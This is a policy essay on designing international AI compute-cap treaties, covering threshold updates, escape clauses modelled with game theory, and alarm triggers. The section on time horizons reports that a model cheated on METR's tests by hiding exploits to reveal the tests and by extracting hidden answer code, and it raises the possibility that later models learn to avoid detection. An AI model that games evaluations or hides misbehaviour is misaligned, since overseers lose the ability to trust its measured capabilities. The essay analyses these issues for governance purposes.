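The European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary law. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. Either institution can block the change, but a single country cannot, because the Council decides by qualified majority. The Commission received this power for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or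 the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, without changing the threshold.

Even with this procedure, it is not obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. More efficient training makes a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more dangerous than before, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but as more companies pass 10^25, it no longer identifies only the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission can settle this because EU members have already accepted majority lawmaking and a common court. Rival powers have accepted neither, so although the EU shows that legislators can delegate a threshold, it is weak evidence that a treaty between the United States and China could do so.

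### Do quick updates reduce the need to leave?

A state facing an outdated limit can tolerate it, break it, ask for a new one or leave the agreement. Quick updates make asking more attractive, and experience with the ozone treaty suggests that this can work for decades when the parties broadly agree on the direction. Frequent updates would also keep a cap from becoming badly outdated. If efficiency triples each year, a cap revised only every three years will allow training runs with 27 times as much effective compute by the first review. But if governments bargain over every update, Harstad's hold-up problem could return.

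An update can also give a state a reason to cheat. In the repeated game described earlier, each state received 3 a year if both complied, and complied if its discount factor was at least 0.5. Suppose a new limit reduces one state's payoff from mutual compliance to 2, while the other payoffs stay the same. That state's threshold rises to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. If its discount factor is 0.7, it did better by complying with the old limit but now does better by cheating. If the other parties can impose such changes, the state has a greater need for a lawful way out.

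Governments might refuse to join an agreement whose limits can change without their consent. States did join the Montreal Protocol, which allows this, but they had good protection. Adjustments could cover only chemicals they had already agreed to control, and the voting rules gave large groups of states a way to block changes. Domestic law can still stop a treaty body's decisions from taking effect within a country. In 2006 a US federal appeals court held that American judges could not enforce a decision by the Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, partly because of constitutional doubts about giving lawmaking power to an international body. The ruling did not concern adjustments, and Congress had separately told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own schedule whenever the Protocol did. An AI treaty would probably need similar domestic legislation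 in advance.

Some surprises would also require more than a technical update. Tightening the limits on CFCs would not have controlled HFCs, chemicals that had replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate, so governments had to adopt a full amendment in Kigali in 2016. Similarly, lowering a FLOP threshold would not do much to control a new kind of AI that needed little computation.

Negotiators could partly address the consent objection by agreeing on a range in advance. For example, a technical body could set the cap anywhere between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, but any number outside that range would need every party's consent. When they signed, states would know the strictest limit they could face. If efficiency tripled every year and the body kept lowering the cap from 10^27 FLOP to compensate, it would reach the bottom of the range after about 2.1 years, and governments would have to negotiate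 again.

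## How can an escape clause make cooperation last?

Updating a limit quickly helps when it no longer suits any party. But a surprise can also affect one party much more than the others, such as when a hostile neighbour outside the treaty starts training a far larger system. The other parties may then have no reason to change the cap, and an escape clause would let the threatened government exceed it openly for a time.

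The worry is that every government would use an escape clause whenever it liked. Political scientists and economists have studied this problem most closely for tariffs, and their answers depend mainly on what a state must give up or prove to use the clause.

### A price agreed in advance

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two countries that trade a single good. In every period each government sets a tariff, which raises its own firm's profits and hurts its consumers and the foreign firm. Governments care about consumers, tariff revenue and profits, but the weight they give to profits changes at random, for instance after a jump in import prices or a change in domestic politics. Each government knows its own current weight but not the other's, and neither knows what the weights will be later.

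The tariffs form a prisoner's dilemma like the compute-cap game described earlier. If the only penalty for cheating is the permanent end of cooperation, governments must be patient enough to resist the largest temptation that could ever arise. Let *B* be that largest one-period gain from cheating, *P* the average payoff from cooperation and *N* the average payoff when both cheat. The discount factor *d* must then satisfy

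*d* > *B*/(*P* − *N* + *B*)

In the compute-cap game, where *P* is 3 and *N* is 1, this gives the thresholds found earlier, which are 0.5 when the payoff from cheating alone is 5 and 0.75 when a surprise might raise it to 9. A state with a discount factor of 0.7 would cooperate for years while the payoff was 5, then cheat the first time a surprise raised it to 9.

Rosendorff and Milner therefore add a third option. A government may exceed the agreed tariff for one period if it publicly pays a penalty, *k*, which the two governments set before the game began. The other side tolerates this because it may want to use the clause itself later. In the next period, both return to the agreed tariffs. Nobody has to force the government to pay, because exceeding the limit without paying counts as cheating and ends cooperation. The international body only has to check that the government has paid and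 tell the others.

If the penalty is too low, governments escape all the time and the agreement achieves little. If it is above a ceiling that Rosendorff and Milner call *K*, a government under severe pressure prefers to cheat and give up the agreement for good. Below the ceiling, the agreement survives a surprise of any size, because a government that cheats gets the same immediate gain as one that escapes, and avoids only the penalty.

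Identical countries in the model agree on a moderate penalty. Countries that differ would find it harder to agree, because a government that can resist its own industries would want a high penalty and one that often gives in to them would want a low one. Rosendorff and Milner leave that bargaining to later research, although it would probably matter a great deal between governments with unequal AI industries.

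Rosendorff and Milner also argue that an escape clause makes an agreement easier to conclude. The political scientist James Fearon had pointed out that states bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time. A state that can suspend the terms in a bad year has less reason to hold out for better ones, much as an end date reassured the coffee exporters. Rosendorff and Milner suspect that renegotiating a whole agreement is more burdensome and succeeds less often than using an escape clause, though they do not compare the two in their model.

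Rosendorff and Milner did not test their model statistically, but their evidence is suggestive. For example, governments used the costly escape clause in the world trade rules only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but turned to cheaper anti-dumping duties more than two thousand times from 1970.

### When only the government knows its reasons

Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, examined false claims more closely. In their model, each government observes how much political pressure it is under. Other governments may notice the pressure but cannot verify how strong it is.

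Suppose the agreement sets a low tariff limit for normal times and a higher one for exceptional times, and governments can use the higher limit without giving anything up. Any government that wants a higher tariff will then say that times are exceptional. Bagwell and Staiger prove that this arrangement is no better than a single, well-chosen limit. If a treaty capped training at 10^27 FLOP but let each state declare an emergency and use 10^28, the cap would in effect be 10^28.

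The threat to end cooperation does not help here, because it deters only cheating that others can recognise. A false claim looks exactly like an honest one. The clause itself must therefore make escaping costly, and Bagwell and Staiger examine several ways to do this:

- The escaping government pays the other side, and pays more the higher it sets its tariff. If governments are patient enough, such payments can produce the tariffs that are best for the two countries together, whatever the pressure.
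- The escaping government must apply the emergency tariff in full. This puts off a government under little pressure, which would have preferred something lower. For a compute cap it would be a perverse rule, since it would oblige a state to train a larger system than it wanted.
- A government that has just escaped must wait before it can do so again. Escaping for a weak reason today then leaves it without the clause if a strong reason appears tomorrow. Bagwell and Staiger show that this improves on a single limit if governments are patient, all levels of pressure are equally likely and the emergency limit is only slightly above the normal one.

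### How large should the penalty be?

This example uses invented numbers and a much simpler model than the published ones to find a workable penalty for the compute-cap game. Two states play once a year, each with a discount factor of 0.7. Every year, each state has an independent 10 percent chance of a surprise that raises its payoff for exceeding the cap alone from 5 to 9 for that year only. Nobody else can tell whether a state has had a surprise.

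Without an escape clause, the first surprise ends cooperation. The chance that neither state has a surprise in a given year is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agreement has a 19 percent chance of collapsing each year. On average it collapses after about 5 years (1/0.19 ≈ 5.3).

Now suppose a state may exceed the cap for a year if it pays a penalty *k* to the other state, which keeps to the cap. If both do so in the same year, their penalties cancel out.

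| This year | Chance | Payoffs | Average per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state has a surprise | 81% | 3 and 3 | 3 |
| One state has a surprise and escapes | 18% | 9 − *k* for that state, *k* for the other | 4.5 |
| Both have a surprise and escape | 1% | 1 and 1 | 1 |

A state that has had no surprise would get 5 − *k* instead of 3 by falsely claiming one. The penalty *k* must therefore be at least 2 to remove any gain from a false claim.

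The highest workable penalty depends on what a surprised state would lose by cheating instead of paying. An average year under the agreement is worth 0.81 × 3 + 0.18 × 4.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 3.25 to each state, compared with 1 a year after a collapse. Cheating would therefore cost the state 2.25 a year from next year on, which is worth

2.25 × 0.7/(1 − 0.7) = 5.25

today. A surprised state will pay anything up to about 5.25 to stay in.

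Any penalty between 2 and about 5.25 therefore stops false claims and keeps a surprised state in the agreement. A penalty of 3 is within this range and would leave the other state exactly as well off as if both had complied, so full compensation is possible. The agreement is then worth 3.25/0.3, or about 10.8, to each state at signature, compared with about 8.5 without the clause.

If the penalty were 0.5, both states would escape every year and receive 1 each, the same as with no agreement. If the penalty were 6, a surprised state would refuse to accept it, and the agreement would collapse after about 5 years, as before.

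The ceiling also depends on who receives the penalty. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the penalty is a cost to the escaping state and the other side gains nothing from it. In this example, that would lower the ceiling from 5.25 to about 4.3, because states would expect to pay penalties in the future without receiving any.

Rosendorff and Milner also claim that an escape clause can sustain cooperation at any discount factor, however low. This holds by their definition, which counts an escape as cooperation. In this example, a discount factor of 0.4 would lower the ceiling to 1.5. Any penalty that a surprised state would accept would then be too small to stop false claims. The agreement might remain formally in force while its members ignored the cap whenever they liked.

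A waiting period would not be enough here either. The right to escape free of charge is worth at most 0.6 a year to a state, because it has a 10 percent chance of bringing an extra 6. In today's terms, a state loses 0.42 if it gives up that right for one year and 1.4 if it gives it up for ever, both less than the 2 it gains from a false claim. Waiting periods are better suited to small departures from a limit, where a false claim gains little. Bagwell and Staiger analysed that case.

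### Should the cap have slack, or should inspectors check each escape?

Instead of charging for an escape, the parties could set a looser limit from the start. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) compares this with an escape that a government can use only after a costly investigation confirms its reasons. The comparison excludes payments between states.

Slack requires no investigation, but a government will use it whenever it gains, including in years when nothing unusual has happened. A verified escape limits the damage to exceptional years, but the parties have to pay for an investigation each time. In the best arrangement that Beshkar and Bond find, a government whose reasons are verified may raise its tariff to the level that is best for all countries together, which is lower than the level it would choose for itself. It must also have stronger reasons than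 it would require of itself, because it does not count the harm its tariff does to others.

In the model, the best cap stays the same or rises as investigations become more expensive, because more of the flexibility has to come from slack. Among countries that each make up less than half of the world market, those whose policies do more harm to others should have lower caps and rely more on verified escapes.

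Tariff data from 114 countries between 1996 and 2009 fit this pattern. A country with more market power as an importer can do more harm to foreign exporters. From the 5th to the 95th percentile of market power, the likelihood that a product's tariff was below its limit fell from 81 to 67 percent on one measure and from 89 to 59 percent on another. Emergency tariffs were rare everywhere, but their likelihood rose from 0.2 to 0.7 percent on the first measure and from 0.05 to 1 percent on the second.

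In Beshkar and Bond's main model, a tariff hurts other countries by lowering the prices their exporters receive. They show that the trade-off between slack and verification also holds when a tariff does harm in other ways. The main requirements are that a government under more pressure wants a higher tariff and that other countries lose when it gets one. Applying this to AI is an extrapolation, but a compute cap plausibly meets similar conditions, since a government under more pressure would want larger training runs and other states could lose from them. Suppose a cap of 10^26 FLOP would be enough in ordinary years and raising it to 10^27 would harm the other parties by 0.5 a year on average. If surprises come once a decade, keeping the lower cap and investigating each escape is better as long as an investigation costs less than 5 in the same units. If the harm were 2 a year, an investigation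 could cost up to 20. For very capable AI the harm could be large, which favours a tight cap with verified escapes, provided inspectors can confirm a government's reasons.

If inspectors caught every false claim, the parties would no longer need a penalty of at least 2 to deter lying, but the penalty's ceiling of 5.25 would remain.

### When the advantage outlasts the escape

When a government removes an emergency tariff, foreign firms can start selling again, and the exporting country recovers much of what it lost. But a state that uses an escape year to train a system with 10^28 FLOP still has that system when it returns to the cap, and can use it to design chips, write software or train better small systems within the limit.

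In Rosendorff and Milner's model, each period brings new shocks, and an escape gives no advantage in later periods. To add such an advantage to the illustration, suppose that an escape gives the state an extra payoff of *a* in every later year, at the other state's expense, and that the state keeps it whether or not the agreement survives. With a discount factor of 0.7, the advantage is worth *a* × 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33*a*, today.

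A state that makes a false claim now gets 5 − *k* + 2.33*a*, so the penalty must be at least 2 + 2.33*a* to deter it. The upper limit on the penalty stays at 5.25. A surprised state keeps the advantage whether it pays the penalty or cheats, so the advantage gives it no extra reason to pay. Its future gains from its own escapes and its losses from the other state's escapes cancel out on average.

| Lasting advantage per year (*a*) | Lowest penalty that stops false claims | Highest penalty a surprised state will pay | Penalty that fully compensates the other state |
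|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.17 | 5.25 | 4.17 |
| 1 | 4.33 | 5.25 | 5.33 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.25 | 6.5 |

No penalty works once *a* exceeds about 1.4, which is less than half of the 3 that a state receives in a year of mutual compliance. Full compensation becomes impossible once *a* passes a value just below 1. Between these two values, the clause still works but leaves the other state worse off.

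Better inspections would not raise the limit of 1.4. Above that limit, the agreement and its escape clause both fail, because even a state that has had no surprise gains by openly breaking the cap. The lasting advantage is worth more to it than the rest of the agreement.

More patient governments would not help much either. If the discount factor were 0.9, the limit on *a* would rise only from 1.4 to about 2. A patient government cares more about keeping the agreement, but also about gaining a lasting advantage. The limit stays below 2.25, the yearly value of the agreement, however patient the two states are.

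The speed at which the advantage fades matters more. If the other state caught up fast enough to halve the advantage every year, the agreement could hold with a first-year advantage of up to about 3. If the advantage instead grew by 20 percent a year, perhaps because a better system speeds up research on the next one, the limit would fall to about 0.7. If it grew by more than about 43 percent a year, it would grow faster than the state discounts the future, and even a tiny initial advantage would outweigh any penalty the state would accept. Negotiators might therefore achieve more by limiting the advantage a state can keep after using the escape clause than by raising the penalty for using it.

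The same reasoning may explain a pattern that Rosendorff and Milner noticed in arms control. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and most of the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks have no clause for a temporary escape, though some allow withdrawal. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic demands over weapons than over trade. Another explanation is that a state building missiles during a temporary escape would still know how to build them afterwards, and might still have them. Both explanations could be true, but if domestic pressure over AI turns out to be as volatile as it is over trade, only the second would apply to AI.

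### Shared, dangerous and invented surprises

The illustration assumes that when one state uses the escape clause, the other keeps to the cap and accepts payment. But a government that sees its rival start a 10^28 FLOP run might start its own. Both would then receive 1, and the first state would have paid a penalty without gaining an advantage. A state that expected this response would do better to exceed the cap in secret. An escape clause therefore depends on the other parties' restraint while one party uses it, and restraint is harder when a rival may be gaining a military advantage than when it is protecting its shoe industry.

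Payment may also be a poor remedy. The example measures the penalty and the harm in the same units, but governments may be unwilling to accept any sum of money as compensation for a loss of security.

In the example, surprises affect each state independently. In AI, a published discovery could tempt both to escape at once. If both did, each would receive 1 instead of 3, and the clause would have given them only a year without a cap. They would do better to change the limit together.

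With these numbers, an escape also raises the two states' combined payoff from 6 to 9, but that total leaves out everyone else. If the system trained during the escape were dangerous to the whole world, a penalty that satisfied both governments could still permit a reckless training run. The parties might then want an upper limit that applies even during an escape.

Finally, the tariff models take political pressure on a government as given. Buzard (2020), in *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions*, instead lets industries choose how hard to lobby. If strong pressure is enough to trigger the escape clause, an industry has a reason to create that pressure whatever the state of the economy, and the clause no longer separates exceptional years from ordinary ones. Buzard argues that this explains why the World Trade Organization ties emergency tariffs to measurable economic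 conditions rather than to the political pressure a government reports. Similarly, if a treaty let a government exceed the cap whenever it felt seriously threatened by foreign progress, an AI company that wanted to train a larger system would have a reason to exaggerate what its foreign rivals were doing.

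## What should trigger a review or an escape after an AI surprise?

A treaty can make such exaggeration harder by tying reviews and escapes to events that the other parties can check. Drafters can choose from at least five kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What it measures | Who can check it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Resources spent on a system | Inspectors, chip sellers, cloud companies | Move computation to a stage that doesn't count |
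| Capability test scores | What a system did in one test setup | Testers with access to the system | Choose a favourable setup or scoring rule |
| Incidents | Harm that has come to light | Victims, companies, police | Stage an incident, or hide one |
| A non-member catching up | Chips and data centres outside the treaty | Mainly intelligence agencies | Exaggerate the outsider's progress |
| Failed verification | Missing access or data | Any party | Shut inspectors out on purpose |

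Parties have reasons both to set off a trigger falsely and to keep it from going off when it should. A government that wants to exceed the cap benefits from an alarm about a rival's system, and a developer that wants to be left alone benefits if its own system scores low.

### Counting chips, incidents and missed inspections

Compute is the easiest of these triggers to measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties published since 2023 and found that most of them rely on a training-compute threshold. Authorities can require reports from chip sellers and cloud companies, and can look for signs of undeclared data centres in satellite and infrared images, electricity use and customs records. But the proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and researchers disagree about whether to count only pre-training or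 also the computation used to improve and run a model afterwards. A compute trigger would also miss a dangerous system trained below the threshold.

Counting chips works better for spotting a non-member that is catching up. The case Finke considers most representative is a state outside the treaty that was far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take twelve. If the trigger is the start of construction, members have at least a few months before the outsider can begin training, whereas waiting for the release of the finished model leaves them none. The evidence for an early trigger would come mostly from intelligence agencies, which are reluctant to show other governments how they got it. A member could even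 help set off the trigger by selling the outsider the chips.

Incidents are easier for the public to understand. Scholefield and colleagues think that people may respond only to concrete harm, and they recommend requiring companies to report incidents and letting citizens report them too. The drawback of an incident trigger is that somebody has already been hurt. Finke notes that it can also be hard to tell whether the AI system or its user, owner or manufacturer was responsible. Staged incidents are already a worry for ending a pause, and they would also give a government that wants to escape an excuse to do so.

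Failed verification is close to a yes-or-no trigger, because inspectors either enter a data centre or they don't. It also covers cases where nobody can tell whether a surprise has happened. But any party can set it off by refusing inspectors, so a treaty should give the resulting rights only to the other parties. Verification can also fail when no party is at fault, as when the pandemic halted New START's inspections. An automatic release would then have lifted the treaty's limits on nuclear arsenals.

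### A time horizon of 11, 71 or more than 270 hours

Capability tests come closest to measuring what the parties care about, but the result can depend heavily on the method. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

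Suppose a treaty required a review as soon as any system's time horizon exceeded 24 hours.

| METR's treatment of the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | 24-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not met |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Met |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | Met |

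METR does not consider any of these figures robust. A treaty could require METR's standard method, which would at least prevent governments from choosing a scoring rule after seeing the result. But that method gives an interval from 5 to 40 hours, which includes the trigger. METR's suite has too few long tasks to narrow the interval much. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

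The standard method may also be wrong for a treaty. Counting a stolen answer as a failure makes sense when measuring software skills, but governments worried about dangerous AI might think that breaking into the exam is exactly the kind of ability they need to know about.

METR had no reliable number, but it concluded from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. This suggests a different kind of trigger, in which a panel of experts decides whether a system is a surprise and treats the test score as one piece of evidence. Such a panel could weigh a doubtful measurement, though a government that disliked the panel's finding could dispute a judgement more easily than a number.

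The panel would need better access than METR had. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR did not change its conclusions because of their review, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR also gives a reason to be careful with periods when few problems are seen. It was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, a fall in incident reports could mean safer systems or better concealment.

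### A score of 62.7 or 99.9 percent

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, produced a similar problem without cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a system must work out without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent in one setup and 99.9 percent in another.

The two setups used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what it can remember between steps. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. The harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI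 number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

Within the Standard harness, Astra's score also ranged from 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum. A developer could stay below a trigger of, say, 50 percent just by submitting its model at a low setting, or impress investors by submitting it at a high one. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

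A treaty would need both kinds of measurement. To judge how dangerous a system is, testers should use the best available harness, because whoever deploys the system will use it too. To judge whether there has been a jump, they should test the old and new systems with the same harness. According to TNW, many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. The jump from 7.8 to 62.7 percent is smaller than the one reported, but a sensible trigger would still have caught it.

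Even a correctly measured jump in puzzle-solving would not show that a system was dangerous. ARC Prize considers Astra a step-function change in frontier capabilities, but stresses that the games are tightly bounded and lack the open-endedness of the real world. Once a model scores nearly 100 percent, the test also can't measure the next jump, so the parties would need new tests about as often as developers' models reached that score.

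Finke mentions limits based directly on capabilities, such as a ban on systems that can copy themselves without help. Such limits might never need relaxing because they would target the danger itself. He does not recommend them yet, partly because nobody has defined capability levels in a way that withstands deliberate gaming.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even an honest test with a fixed method will produce mostly false alarms if real surprises are rare. Suppose that 2 percent of quarters contain a real capability surprise. A test detects 90 percent of these, but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of the quarters without one. In 1,000 quarters:

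- 20 contain a real surprise, and the test catches 18 of them.
- 980 do not, and the test raises a false alarm in 49 of them.
- The parties therefore receive 67 alarms, of which 18 are real.

About 27 percent of the alarms (18 of 67) would be real. If a government or company faked an alarm in another 5 percent of the quiet quarters, that share would fall to about 16 percent.

The result depends most on how common surprises are, which nobody knows. It would help a great deal to run a second, independent test with the same error rates, but only after an alarm.

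| Quarters with a real surprise | Alarms that are real | Alarms that are real after a second test confirms them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 87% |
| 5% | 49% | 94% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |

AI moved so fast in 2026 that one government could reasonably accept the bottom row of the table while a more sceptical one accepted the top. They would read the same alarm differently, even if both trusted the test. Requiring two tests to agree would catch only 81 percent of real surprises, because each test misses a tenth of them. The second test also has to be independent, because running METR's suite again with the same tasks and scoring rule would repeat any mistake caused by either.

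How the parties should respond to an alarm depends on how much a mistake would harm them. If an alarm released every party from the cap for a year, each state in the compute-cap game described earlier would get 1 instead of 3 that year, so it would lose 2 with each false alarm. With 49 false alarms for every 18 real ones, a release after a real alarm would have to be worth at least 2 × 49/18, or about 5.4, to each state to make up for the false ones, which is more than a state gains from a whole year of mutual compliance.

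Suppose instead that an alarm only obliged the parties to meet, and that each meeting counted as a loss of 0.1. They would meet 67 times to catch 18 real surprises, so the meetings would be worthwhile if each one held over a real surprise brought a benefit of only 0.1 × 67/18, or about 0.37. This is a strong argument for letting a single alarm start talks, with the cap still in force, and for requiring confirmation before anyone may exceed the cap.

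The talks need a deadline so that members have time to respond. If a non-member can build a data centre in four months, a meeting within thirty days leaves the members about three months to act before the non-member can start training, while a six-month review leaves none. Alternatively, the parties could make the test stricter. A version that raised false alarms in only 1 percent of quiet quarters would miss 40 percent of real surprises, but about 55 percent of its alarms would be real. For a clause that only starts talks, the more sensitive test is probably better.

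### Agreed Statement D

The closest precedent for such a clause is in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles. The treaty described these defences by the equipment then in use, which was interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Its negotiators knew that another technology, such as lasers, might one day do the same job.

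Agreed Statement D to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the heads of the US and Soviet delegations initialled on 26 May 1972, covered missile defences that used new technology. If anyone created defences "based on other physical principles" that could substitute for the existing equipment, specific limits on them "would be subject to discussion" in the treaty's consultative commission, and then to agreement by amendment (*Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972). The stated purpose was to ensure that the parties kept their promise not to deploy defences beyond those the treaty allowed. A technical breakthrough would therefore start talks but would not free either side to deploy the new system in the meantime.

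This is a good design, but the drafters did not make clear whether a country could develop and test a new kind of defence before the talks. The question became urgent after President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences, some of them based in space. Article V of the treaty banned developing and testing space-based systems. On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty authorised research, testing and development "involving new physical concepts" and ruled out only deployment.

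The next day, in a secret memorandum to McFarlane titled *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, Paul Nitze called the legal question ambiguous. Both governments agreed that the word "create" could include research, development and testing. One group of lawyers thought the treaty as a whole still banned developing and testing new systems unless they were fixed and land-based, but another thought the text did not support this. The negotiating record showed that the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, while the Soviets had resisted and accepted only the limit on deployment. Thirteen years later, the American government stood to gain from the looser reading.

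A serious argument for the broad reading was that Agreed Statement D would have been superfluous if the treaty's ordinary articles already covered future technology, according to a 1987 analysis also titled *ABM Treaty Interpretation*. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, also defended the broad reading in a study for Congress. Senator Sam Nunn concluded that the narrow reading was correct, based on what officials had told the Senate before it approved the treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*).

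The Soviet government said that the American programme would violate the treaty, and several NATO allies objected to the new reading. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, complained that the new reading would gut the treaty. Secretary of State George Shultz then announced that Washington would follow the narrow reading in practice, though it still considered the broad one justified. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed confining the American programme to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without agreement on a wide range of arms limits (Los Angeles Times, *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*). In 1993 the Clinton administration declared the narrow interpretation correct (Malamud, 1993, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*).

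Nitze had noticed that the broad reading could also hurt the United States, which was accusing the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. That accusation depended on reading another agreed statement in the light of the whole treaty. Reading each sentence on its own, as supporters of the broad reading preferred, would strengthen the Soviet defence of the radar.

An AI treaty could run into the same trouble. Suppose it required talks once a party "creates" a system that can automate AI research. A laboratory might argue that it was still testing its system and that the duty to talk would begin only when the system was finished. Drafters could avoid this by setting the trigger at an early, observable stage, such as a test result above a specified level, and by stating whether the work must stop during the talks.

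In 1972 the United States also announced its own trigger. Smith declared that if the two sides did not agree on more complete limits on offensive weapons within five years, American supreme interests "could be jeopardized", which would be a basis for withdrawal. This was much easier to check than the arrival of a new physical principle. The five years ended in 1977 without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002. The declaration may have put some pressure on the talks, but meeting its condition did not make withdrawal attractive.

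### A treaty in which an alarm means a pause

An alarm can also add a duty. Scholefield and colleagues propose what they call a conditional AI safety treaty, in which AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, can trigger a pause:

- The institutes set a compute threshold and revise it. They may add other measures to it.
- Developers of models above the threshold must accept audits by the institutes or other public bodies, which get access to the models' inner workings. The audits take place during development, at intervals that the institutes approve.
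- If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, through loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, the member states must make sure that its development pauses.
- Accredited private auditors check the developers' security and risk management, and cloud companies report how much computation their customers use.

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would ideally cover civilian and military systems, and it would have to include the United States and China. Unlike other proposals, it does not exempt an international research laboratory from its limits.

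Because an alarm leads to a pause, this design can tolerate more false alarms than an escape clause can. A false alarm here delays a model, but under an escape clause it would free parties from their obligations and may start a race that is hard to stop. The pause could still be very expensive for the company concerned, which would complain to its government.

The test is again the weak point. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that a pass is much weaker evidence of danger. A model that answers questions about biology may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that nobody could dispute, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make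 a bioweapon with the system's help. Such a trial would produce far fewer false alarms but take much longer than a set of test questions, and the developer might finish the next model before the result arrived.

Developers could instead be required to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that risks stay below a set level. US nuclear regulators use such levels, including a goal of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years for each reactor. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI system. Scholefield and colleagues let the institutes decide what counts as unacceptable and do not specify how a pause would end.

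The institutes would also have trouble acting together. China had no official AI safety institute in early 2025, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together performed similar functions. The most sensitive tests require security clearances, so each institute might be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. The others would then have to trust its findings. China, for example, would depend on an American institute to raise the alarm about American companies' models.

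Scholefield and Barten belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on existential risks. When it presented the proposal online, a reader objected that dominant countries rarely give up an advantage, citing the difficulty of getting large economies to accept meaningful limits on carbon emissions. The group acknowledged that it had left out dangers such as mass unemployment and extreme inequality. An AI system that behaved safely but put millions of people out of work within a year would be a surprise by any ordinary standard, but it would not trigger the pause.

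### Escape clauses that companies have written for themselves

AI companies already have clauses that let them loosen their own safety rules in response to a competitor's actions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks AI capabilities that could cause severe harm and decides which safeguards they need. When OpenAI updated the policy in April 2025, it wrote that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May of that year as "the foundation" of how it managed the most serious risks.

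OpenAI attached four conditions to this clause. Before lowering its requirements, it would "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the competitor's.

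OpenAI's clause resembles a treaty's escape clause, with a rival's release as the trigger. A release is a better trigger than suspected progress because it is public and outsiders can try to test the released system. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the safeguards are comparable and whether the extra risk is meaningful. The clause also sets no deadline for returning to the old requirements, so an adjustment could easily become permanent.

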